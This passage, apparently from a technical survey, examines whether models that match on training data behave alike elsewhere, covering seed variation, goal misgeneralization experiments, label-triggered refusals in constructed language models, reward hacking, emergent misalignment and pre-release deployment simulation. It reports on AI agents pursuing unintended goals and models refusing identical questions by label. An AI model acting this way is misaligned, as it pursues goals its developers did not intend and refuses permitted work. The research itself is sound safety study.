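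Reizinger and colleagues trained small language models on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, so it never begins a training string. A model can still obey the first rule by adding two b's.

Models with ordinary training obeyed the first rule on an average of 43.7% of such prompts, ranging from 33.9% to 62.9% across 20 seeds. Reizinger and colleagues trained two further groups of models with extra examples that began with rule-breaking prompts. The extra examples ended with unequal numbers of a's and b's in one group and equal numbers in the other.

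| Training | Loss on ordinary held-out strings | Prompts completed with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With unequal extra examples | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With equal extra examples | 0.0199 | 83% |

The models have nearly the same losses but behave differently on impossible prompts. Because the extra examples pushed two of the groups towards opposite answers, the experiment shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce them.

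Few prompts are strictly impossible in real text, so Reizinger and colleagues also considered prompts that are merely very rare. Their example is in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They start with an idealised distribution of text for which earlier researchers had proved that a model matching it would have this ability. They then alter the predictions only after prompts that contain n worked examples, by lowering the probability of the correct answer and raising that of the runner-up until the runner-up is just ahead. The altered distribution now favours the wrong answer on those prompts. Its KL divergence from the original is at most

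log(2/(1 − δ)) · cⁿ,

where δ is the small lead given to the runner-up and c is a number below 1 that reflects how rarely text falls into this pattern by chance. If c were 0.5 and δ close to zero, 20 examples would already bring the divergence below one millionth. However small the tolerance, a long enough prompt can get different top answers from two distributions that count as equivalent. In this construction the two answers have almost equal probabilities, so the change is less dramatic for a model that picks its answers at random according to their probabilities.

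The same problem affects expected disagreement. If d is at most 1, a tolerance of ε allows two models to behave in opposite ways on any set of inputs whose total probability in training is ε or less. Lowering ε shrinks this set, but checking a lower tolerance takes more data. By the calculation at the start of this section, checking a tolerance of one in a million takes about three million samples with no conflicts.

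Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues connect this to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want. Most current alignment methods, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and training on human preferences, work by shaping the training distribution. If several solutions fit that distribution equally well, these methods do not determine which one a model learns.

### Seed differences in recent language models

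BERT is small and old by current standards, and researchers have since measured seed differences in newer language models. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, adding nine new seeds per size to one existing run. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds of the same size, except for two runs of the largest model in which the training loss suddenly spiked.

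The individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It settled at about 0.5, which means that on questions with four equally popular options, two models would give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Models this small make many mistakes, and there is little reason for their wrong answers to match.

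*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used five of the seeds at each size to measure the KL divergence between models on held-out text. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply when they began to use context, although their loss kept falling. After about 2,000 training steps, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

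Models agreed well on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the", but they differed more on rare tokens after training than before it. An average over the training distribution gives these tokens little weight, as Reizinger and colleagues' argument would suggest. The differences are also hard to detect from the loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a model with 300 million weights had losses with a standard deviation of only 0.008.

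The differences can be much larger on data from another source. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of recorded audiobooks. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed affected little besides the order of the data and which units training temporarily switched off. The runs' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings. The run with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. A version with a language model four times as large showed the same pattern over three seeds, with error rates differing by up to 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

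Some behaviours vary between seeds while others do not. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. All three resulting models always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words. But the share of responses that lacked the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Two of these models could count as equivalent in the language they use but not in how reliably they follow a formatting instruction.

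In other cases the runs fall into distinct groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that, at many model sizes, models trained on addition with different seeds formed two clusters, one that did well on problems longer than those in training and one that did badly. The average over all seeds would not describe either cluster.

### When identically trained models generalize alike

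One argument for judging sameness on the training inputs is that identically trained models often generalize in the same way. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared groups of five models fine-tuned with different seeds. The seed affected how harmful the models became, with scores from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case, but fine-tuning substantially increased harmfulness in every case.

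Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched more actively for differences. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on many unrelated questions. They varied the learning schedule to look for runs that fitted the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on artificial data helps models with 3 billion weights. The effect had the same direction in all three seeds for every category of practical task, but on a test of grammar it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

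Some of the apparent variation is also measurement noise. A small test set makes equally good models look different, because each happens to get different questions right. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller size, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the underlying distribution. For the larger size, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so noise explained little of the variation.

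Noise does not explain Ginjala and colleagues' results either. They enlarged one of their test sets from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings and recalculated the ratio of the worst-served accent group's error rate to the best-served group's. The uncertainty due to the choice of recordings fell by a factor of nine, but the ratio's standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

Seeds should matter less when the training data contain more distinguishing inputs. McCoy and colleagues suggest training on a wider range of sentence types, so that solutions that ignore some of them no longer fit. Ginjala and colleagues found some support for this when they increased their data from 460 to 960 hours and made it more varied. With the smaller set, 23 of 30 measures of unequal performance between groups of speakers changed more with the seed than with a 2.7-fold change in audio compression. With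 the larger set, only 6 did. More data alone does not seem to be enough, since going from 100 to 460 hours of similar clean speech had increased the variation between seeds. Ginjala and colleagues tried to separate the effects of variety and quantity, but the results were inconclusive.

A strong inductive bias would also make models alike, because training would keep arriving at the same solution in F*. Reizinger and colleagues compare inductive bias to a prior probability distribution over the models that fit the data. In their experiment, ordinary training never produced a model that completely ignored the matching rule or one that always followed it, although the loss allowed both.

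The bias is not always strong enough to determine which rule a model learns. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studied models whose training data fitted either a rule based on sentence structure or one based on word order. Training loss and held-out accuracy were consistent across seeds, but some runs settled on one rule while others kept switching between the two during training. Some seeds never settled, whatever the mixture of data.

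Larger models may also be more consistent, as Fehlauer and colleagues found on held-out text. But the larger image and speech models still varied under distribution shift.

Agreement between models trained from different seeds is also limited evidence about other models. Retraining with new seeds finds only the solutions that one procedure tends to produce, and a deliberate search for models that disagree may find others. Models with different architectures or training data need not share an inductive bias.

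Agreement between models also doesn't show that they learned what their developers intended. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT were most consistent on passive sentences, where accuracy never exceeded 4%. Nearly every copy inferred from "the senators were helped by the managers" that the senators had helped the managers. Any two copies would look equivalent on these sentences, even though neither matches the intended policy.

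## Judging sameness on the inputs met in deployment

A model helps or harms people only through what it does in use, which is the main argument for comparing models on the deployment distribution. If two models behave identically in every situation they will meet, their users have little reason to tell them apart. In the four-input example, the policies 0110 and 0111 differ only on Z, which never occurs, so a developer could release either one.

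Deployment inputs can also reveal differences that training inputs do not. The best evidence comes from experiments on goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it "goal-environment ambiguity" when two goals can be told apart only on inputs outside training.

### Experiments on goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin next to a wall at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still crossed the levels competently but generally ran past the coin to the end.

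They then trained other agents with the coin at a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of training levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and higher percentages helped more. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agents learned to find the coin anywhere in the level after training with it at random places in the last fifth.

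"Run to the end" is ambiguous because the agent could be heading right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it did so all 114 times it got there. However, the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, and the coin made no detectable difference to them. The first test had separated the coin from the end of the level, but separating moving right from reaching the wall required a new kind of level.

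The same researchers trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared at random places, so it could not rely on location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding runs in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so whether the agent pursued the wrong goal depends on which of these its developers had in mind.

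In these experiments the unintended goal matched the intended one perfectly during training. The match was looser in a game where the agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless, but the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests. It sometimes spent the rest of a run trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

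Shah and colleagues produced a similar failure by changing only the length of a run. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it. If the agent has a shield, a collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples afterward.

One group of agents trained on runs of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In tests lasting 200 steps, these agents often destroyed every monster but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They still collected more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Agents that trained on runs of 100 steps had seen grids without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents that trained on runs of 200 steps.

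Another of their examples is an agent that other researchers built to learn from a partner. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from run to run. In training, its partner always visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with an "anti-expert" that chose a bad order. The agent kept following and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random, although it could observe its reward falling. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, so they counted that as a loss of capability rather than the pursuit of another goal.

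They also found an example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. They gave it a prompt with ten worked examples of arithmetic, each containing two unknown quantities. In each example, the computer asked the user for both values and then gave the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it generated the question "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The ten examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question first".

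The online discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution* conjectures that a model too far from its training data to be aligned will not act intelligently either. These results count against that conjecture, since the CoinRun agent kept its skill at crossing levels while ignoring the coin. But Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is.

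### Later experiments

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is a more systematic study. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then trained most of them in a second stage with another object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

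The agents' choices were fairly coherent, although training had never required them to choose between objects. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score and predicted that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. They were right for 89.7% of the pairs they had not used to calculate the scores. This gives some basis for attributing preferences to the agents outside training.

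Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Agents that finish training on the same object can therefore have different goals in other situations. Shape also influenced the agents more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the gem with the right colour to the line with the right shape. A developer can't assume that an inductive bias found in one set-up will hold in another.

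Brown and Young also used a simple simulation with a few adjustable parameters to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. The simulation predicted them well, even for kinds of training history not used to fit it. If a similar method worked for large models, developers could anticipate some differences before deployment.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports similar evidence from language models. The models were trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every example was factually and logically sound, but the models learned to choose answers by position. Further training on unbiased data reversed this change unevenly.

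In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models that would fail in a controlled way. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each multiple-choice question, then fine-tuned a model with a billion weights to imitate two characters about equally often. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse.

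Next they used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The questions were identical, so a lack of ability cannot explain the refusals. The experiment shows that training can produce such a model from a starting point that contains both characters. It does not show that ordinary models contain similar characters.

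### Unknown and varied deployments

These researchers all chose their test inputs, but a developer who compares models before release has to predict which inputs they will meet. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet friends in restaurants. Its behaviour then was consistent with both "book what she prefers" and "book a restaurant". These goals call for different behaviour in a pandemic, but a developer in 2019 would have had little reason to test the assistant on that situation. Many other conditions stay the same throughout the training data, such as the absence of a major world war, and nobody knows which of them will change.

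A single model also has many deployments. Suppose two models always disagree on medical questions but agree on everything else, and medical questions make up 1% of all use. Their expected disagreement is 1% over the whole service but 100% for a hospital that asks only medical questions. At a tolerance of 5%, the developer would count them as equivalent, but the hospital would not.

The number of requests also matters. If a service answers a billion requests a day, two models that differ on one in a million will differ on a thousand requests a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those requests are about. The definition of expected disagreement allows for this, since d can give more weight to serious conflicts, but someone has to decide in advance which conflicts are serious.

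### Policies that change their own inputs

A model's actions affect which inputs it meets next, so even a perfect forecast of users' requests would not determine the deployment distribution. In Monster Gridworld, a simple case, the agents created the unfamiliar grids by destroying the monsters.

Shah and colleagues studied the effect more closely in Tree Gridworld, where an agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. The grid holds up to ten trees. When n trees are standing, the probability that a new one appears at each step is

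max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n)/log 11).

The chance that a new tree appears on a given step is about 0.22 with five trees standing and 0.09 with one. With none, the agent waits a million steps on average for a new tree. The best policy is therefore to leave trees standing when they are scarce. The agent learned continuously, and nobody reset the grid.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grid was usually full. Any improvement at chopping then earned more reward, whether the agent was learning to "chop sustainably" or "chop as fast as possible". As it became more skilful, it cut down all the trees in most copies of the grid, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. It eventually learned to chop mainly when at least seven trees were standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all of them had gone, it never recovered. A sustainable policy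 and a greedy one start from the same full grid but go on to meet different inputs, because the greedy one cuts down the trees and then mostly meets empty grids.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses the same problem for models that learn by copying an expert. The training examples come from states the expert visited, but the trained model acts in states its own actions lead to. Researchers can sample those states only by running the model.

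Suppose the model departs from the expert in a share ε of the states that the expert visits. If its mistakes did not affect later states, it would make about εT of them in T steps. But one mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where the training examples put no limit on further mistakes. The first mistake happens at any given step with a probability of about ε at most, and a mistake at step t can spoil all the T − t + 1 steps from then on. Adding these up gives roughly εT²/2. The bound that Ross and colleagues state, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier, is

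J(model) ≤ J(expert) + εT²,

where J is the expected total cost of a run and each step costs between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 10 out of a possible 100.

Ross and colleagues note that the extra cost does grow with the square of T in some problems. For example, suppose a model must repeat a digit, 0 or 1, by copying its own previous output, and it copies wrongly one time in a thousand. After one error, all its outputs are wrong until a second error switches the digit back. The table compares the expected number of wrong outputs with the bound.

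| Steps | Wrong outputs if errors had no later effect | Wrong outputs in the copying task | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

A sound comparison of two policies f and g has to run both and check how often they disagree on the states that each one visits. Suppose that at the first step of a 100-step run, f turns left and g turns right, and that they would act alike everywhere on the left and differently everywhere on the right. They then disagree at 1% of the steps in f's run and at every step in g's. A developer who replaces f with g after comparing them only on records of f's use will have measured 1% disagreement, but users will get a policy that acts differently from f at every step.

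*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that compounding errors are a smaller problem for some learners than the bound suggests. These learners are trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. If the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses one rule for all time steps, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the learner's performance within a fixed gap of the expert's grows in proportion to T instead of T². If the expert sometimes acts at random, quadratic growth can be unavoidable.

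In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the copy worse relative to the expert, once the results were adjusted for the larger rewards available in longer runs. These results are reassuring about how such models learn, but someone who has measured only a rate of disagreement still needs the bound. If they know only that two policies differ on 0.1% of the states one of them visits, an extra cost of 10 in 100 steps remains possible.

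### The dispute over "in distribution" for language models

Instead of forecasting, a developer could try to check whether each deployment input is in distribution, meaning that it resembles the training data, and rely on the training comparison if it is. This is straightforward for CoinRun, because the researchers knew exactly where the coin had been in training, but people disagree about what "in distribution" means for language models.

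Large language models train on so much text that almost any topic or style has appeared in it, but nearly every long prompt is new as an exact sequence of words. Whether a prompt counts as familiar therefore depends on how closely it has to match the training text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that datasets truly outside the training distribution are hard to define for such models. To get a clear case, its experiments use a small model trained from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, and then add typing errors.

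One could instead count a text as unfamiliar when the model assigns it a low probability, but this is close to circular because the model's own output would define what is unfamiliar to it. It also accounts only for changes in the input. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, the task rule, the available tools and the safety policy can change as well. Broad pretraining makes more inputs familiar, but a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

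A participant in the online discussion mentioned above proposed an automatic check for robots. Everything the robot senses would pass through an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, and the robot would stop if the autoencoder could not compress the scene well. For example, a factory robot would shut down if it opened an emergency exit and saw daylight and open sky, which the autoencoder had never learned to compress.

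Another participant objected that the check would miss some changes that matter. Suppose the factory installs a machine with its own AI, and the robot has never worked alongside another AI. The machine might look ordinary enough to compress well, even though two goals could call for different actions in this new situation. The autoencoder might also compress a scene into a representation that means something different from what people expect. The first participant suggested tracking the robot's errors in predicting what it will see next as well, and stopping the robot when they build up. That would catch a machine that behaves surprisingly, but a robot can predict its surroundings perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal.

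Barzdukas and colleagues' model answered questions labelled with one letter and refused the same questions labelled with another. Most people would say that the two sets come from nearly the same distribution, and a measure of text similarity would probably rate them as close. But how far apart two inputs are for a model depends on what the model has learned to respond to, which is part of what we are trying to find out when we compare goals. It is therefore safer to describe how the inputs were collected than to call them "in distribution".

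### Comparing models on a family of deployments

Since nobody knows the deployment distribution exactly, a developer can list several plausible ones and require the expected disagreement to stay within ε on each. These might differ in their user groups, languages and tools. If two models meet this bound on every distribution, they also meet it on any mixture of them, because the expected disagreement on a mixture is a weighted average of the disagreements on its parts. The bound would then apply to the hospital as long as one of the distributions consisted of medical questions.

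Checking a family of distributions requires more testing than checking one. To be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below 0.1% on all 20 distributions in a family, a developer needs about 6,000 samples without a disagreement from each, or 120,000 in total, compared with 3,000 for a single distribution. The family may still leave out the deployment that matters.

Records of recent use can help to choose the inputs for this comparison. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take the openings of conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details and have a candidate model write the next response. They use the responses to estimate how often the candidate will misbehave, then check the estimates after release. Real conversations also give the model fewer signs that it is being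 tested.

Williams and colleagues studied the kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from challenging prompts. Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, but OpenAI reports that WildChat, a public collection, also gives surprisingly accurate predictions of real failure rates.

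The method works least well for models that use tools, because their behaviour depends on files, network services and other things outside the conversation. The inputs also depend on the earlier model's policy, because the saved openings can include its replies, and a new model might have led the same users to ask different questions.

#### Worst cases and minimax regret

A stricter approach is to look for the worst situation within a family. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to training on a family of levels, such as mazes with different layouts. A policy's regret on a level is the best expected return any policy could achieve there minus its own expected return. Minimax regret training searches for the policy whose largest regret on any level is smallest.

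They first prove that ordinary training can accept the wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels distinguishes the intended goal from another one. A policy that pursues the other goal loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, it accepts this one whenever α ≤ ε. The policy can still lose heavily in deployment if most of the levels there distinguish the two goals.

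Minimax regret rules this out. Because a policy can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret on every level. Any policy within ε of that optimum has regret of at most ε on each level, so it loses at most ε on average in any deployment made up of those levels. With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.01, ordinary training may accept a policy that loses 0.01 on average in training and nearly everything after release. A policy within 0.02 of the minimax optimum loses at most 0.02 on average both in training and after release.

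Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested practical versions of this idea in three small grid worlds. With ordinary training, agents learned the intended goal only once about 10% of levels were distinguishing in two of the worlds, and about 1% in the third. The other training methods used an adversary, a program that picks levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all of these methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some needed fewer.

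The most successful adversary could also edit levels, and the researchers gave it the exact best return for each one. It worked well in all three worlds even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Developers seldom know the best possible return, though, and when the same adversary had to estimate it from the agent's past results, training with it did worse than ordinary training in a world of keys and chests. The agent rarely did well by chance on the distinguishing levels there, so its past results gave a poor estimate of the best possible return. With no distinguishing levels in training, the adversary succeeded only if its edits could create them.

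The guarantee depends on whether the search finds the bad levels, the reward is reliable on those levels, and the family contains the deployment. Because the guarantee concerns return rather than outputs, two policies that both meet the standard may still fail a comparison of outputs. Under a worst-case test of outputs, though, a single implausible member of the family can make two models count as different.

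#### Updating as use changes

Developers can also repeat the comparison, or retrain the model, as new inputs arrive. *From Approximation to Emergence* likens ensuring the robustness of large language models to monitoring a changing system rather than certifying a fixed one. A judgement that two models are equivalent would then be valid only for a set period.

DAgger, Ross and colleagues' training method for imitation, runs the current model, asks the expert what to do in each state the model visits, adds the answers to the data and trains again. If the model disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states it visits, and a single wrong action adds at most u to the later cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the total extra cost is at most uεT. With u = 1, ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this bound is 0.1 instead of 10. The improvement disappears if one wrong action can ruin the rest of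 the run, since u can then be as large as T. The method also needs an expert who can label the new states, and someone has to let imperfect models act to reach them.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a case in which repeated training on newer questions never gets a model to answer the latest ones. They labelled questions with the years 2024 to 2027 and fine-tuned a model on a mixture of three policies. Each policy answered questions up to its cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. The model mostly followed the 2024 policy at first. After reinforcement learning on 2025 questions, it followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and after further training on 2026 questions, it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

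None of the three policies answered 2027 questions, so training had no better policy to select. The result illustrates a risk but doesn't show how likely it is. A developer who compared this model each year with one that answered every question would find them increasingly alike on past inputs, but would still be wrong to expect them to match on the next year's.

Shah and colleagues discuss a way to catch some differences as they arise. A developer keeps several models that all fit the training data, runs them together and passes an input to a person whenever they disagree. The developer doesn't have to predict which inputs will distinguish the models, but requiring unanimous agreement could send many inputs to people. The method also misses any input on which all the models make the same mistake, as nearly all the copies of BERT did on passive sentences.

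## Judging sameness on all possible inputs

A developer who compares two models on every possible input does not have to forecast how people will use them. The result also holds under distribution shift, because any new distribution draws its inputs from the set already compared. It holds even when the models' actions change their later inputs. Two models that agree exactly on every input act alike in the first situation, so, chance events aside, they reach the same second situation and act alike there too. This guarantee is weaker if the comparison allows small differences between the models. Suppose one model always turns left and the other turns right one time in a thousand. After 100 steps, there is a 9.5% chance that the other model has gone somewhere the first never goes.

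Comparing all inputs also suits models whose worst action would be catastrophic. Suppose two models control a chemical plant and disagree on one sensor reading in ten billion, where one model opens a valve that should stay shut. A developer would need about 30 billion samples without a conflict to show that disagreement is this rare, and the rarity would not protect the plant from an attacker who could fake the reading. A worst-case comparison counts the models as different however improbable the reading is. People who debate whether training could produce deceptive models also often treat models as functions over all inputs. However, it is hard to tell whether two such functions are the same.

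### When agreement on some inputs guarantees agreement on all

For some networks, agreement throughout a small region of inputs guarantees agreement on all inputs. A network applies a fixed curve, called an activation function, between its layers of weighted sums. One example is tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Tanh is analytic, which means that near any point it exactly equals a polynomial with infinitely many terms. Weighted sums and compositions of analytic functions are also analytic, so a whole tanh network is analytic. Two analytic functions agree everywhere if they agree exactly throughout any open region, however small (an open region leaves some room in every direction around each of its points). But even a small region contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can check all of it by running the models.

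*Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) shows that, for tanh networks with one fixed architecture and P weights, 2P + 1 inputs picked at random from any open region are enough. With probability 1, any two of these networks that have exactly the same outputs on those inputs have the same outputs on every input. The argument extends to other analytic activation functions. Comparing two networks with 7 billion weights each this way would take about 14 billion inputs.

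Many networks instead use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. ReLU has a corner at 0, so it is not analytic. A network that always outputs 0 and one that outputs ReLU(x − 3) give the same output for every x up to 3 and different outputs above 3. For any finite list of test inputs, placing the corner above the largest one gives two different networks that agree on the whole list. Grohs and Trödler cite a proof that no finite set of inputs can distinguish all ReLU networks with one hidden layer, even after excluding those with redundant neurons.

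The guarantee for tanh networks is not much help in practice, because it requires exact outputs. Consider two networks with a single hidden neuron:

f(x) = ½(1 + tanh(10(x − 3))) and g(x) = ½(1 + tanh(10(x − 6))).

The output of f switches from 0 to 1 near x = 3, and the output of g near x = 6. Each network has four weights, so nine random inputs between 0 and 1 are enough in theory to tell them apart. But neither output exceeds about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ on that interval. A computer using ordinary 64-bit numbers rounds tanh to −1 there and returns 0 for both networks on all nine inputs. The networks differ clearly at x = 4.5, where f is almost exactly 1 and g is almost exactly 0.

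Grohs and Trödler also prove a result for approximate agreement. If the weights stay within a bounded set that keeps clear of degenerate networks, such as those with a disconnected neuron, then

largest difference anywhere in a bounded region ≤ (largest difference on the test inputs) / δ,

where δ is a positive constant that depends on the test inputs and on the set of weights. The constant can be extremely small. If the set of weights includes f and g and the region runs from 0 to 10, δ is at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Rounding errors of 10⁻¹⁶ would then allow a difference of more than 20, which says nothing about networks whose outputs lie between 0 and 1.

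Networks with more complicated behaviour can differ in the same way. *On the approximation of functions by tanh neural networks* (2021) shows that tanh networks with one hidden layer can approximate analytic functions on a bounded cube. Two networks might approximate the same function inside the cube and give unrelated outputs outside it.

If an observer sees rounded outputs, collecting more samples helps only slowly. Grohs and Trödler proved that for any method of reconstructing a tanh network from such outputs, the worst-case root-mean-square error falls no faster than 1/√m, where m is the number of samples. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes at least a hundred times as many samples. This limit applies until m passes a threshold that can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

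Language models pose a further problem because their inputs are sequences of tokens. No prompt lies halfway between two sequences that differ in one token, so prompts never fill an open region. A theorem about randomly chosen points can also fail on a set of points with total probability zero, and that set might include every prompt that anyone could type.

### Finite-state machines and the number of tests

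Theorists of computing studied the same question for finite-state machines. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states, and each input makes it produce an output and either change state or stay in the same one. Edward Moore proved in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the observer knows nothing about its size, because some larger machine would have given the same results but behave differently later. If two machines with n and m states behave differently at all, though, they do so on some sequence of at most n + m − 1 inputs, so a bound on the number of states also limits how long the tested sequences need to be.

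Engineers use this fact in conformance testing, which checks a device against a specification without looking inside it. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) gives the usual definition of a sufficient set of tests, which is called m-complete if it detects every machine with at most m states that behaves differently from the specification.

The number of tests grows quickly with the number of states the device might have. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) states that a standard method needs on the order of

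n² · kᵉ⁺¹

tests, where n is the number of states in the specification, k is the number of possible inputs at each step and e is the number of extra states the device might have. Suppose the specification is a keypad with ten digits that never opens a door, which takes only one state. A faulty keypad that opens the door after a secret six-digit code needs six states, one for each stage of the code, so e is 5. The formula gives 10⁶ tests, which is the number of six-digit codes. If the secret code could have 20 digits, it gives 10²⁰.

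According to *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016), it is hard in practice to estimate how many states a device might have. For a language model that reads at most 1,000 tokens, an upper bound is easy to find but too large to be useful. The text read so far can serve as the state, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of exactly 1,000 tokens alone. A computer that tried a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10³⁰.

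### Checking by analysis

If a developer has access to the weights, analysis can sometimes replace testing. Each ReLU in a network is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving 0. For any fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, both networks are linear functions, and linear programming, a standard and efficient technique, can find the largest gap between their outputs. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that the corresponding question about a single network reduces to linear programming if the network has no activation functions. The number of patterns makes this approach difficult, since two networks with 300 ReLUs between them could have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

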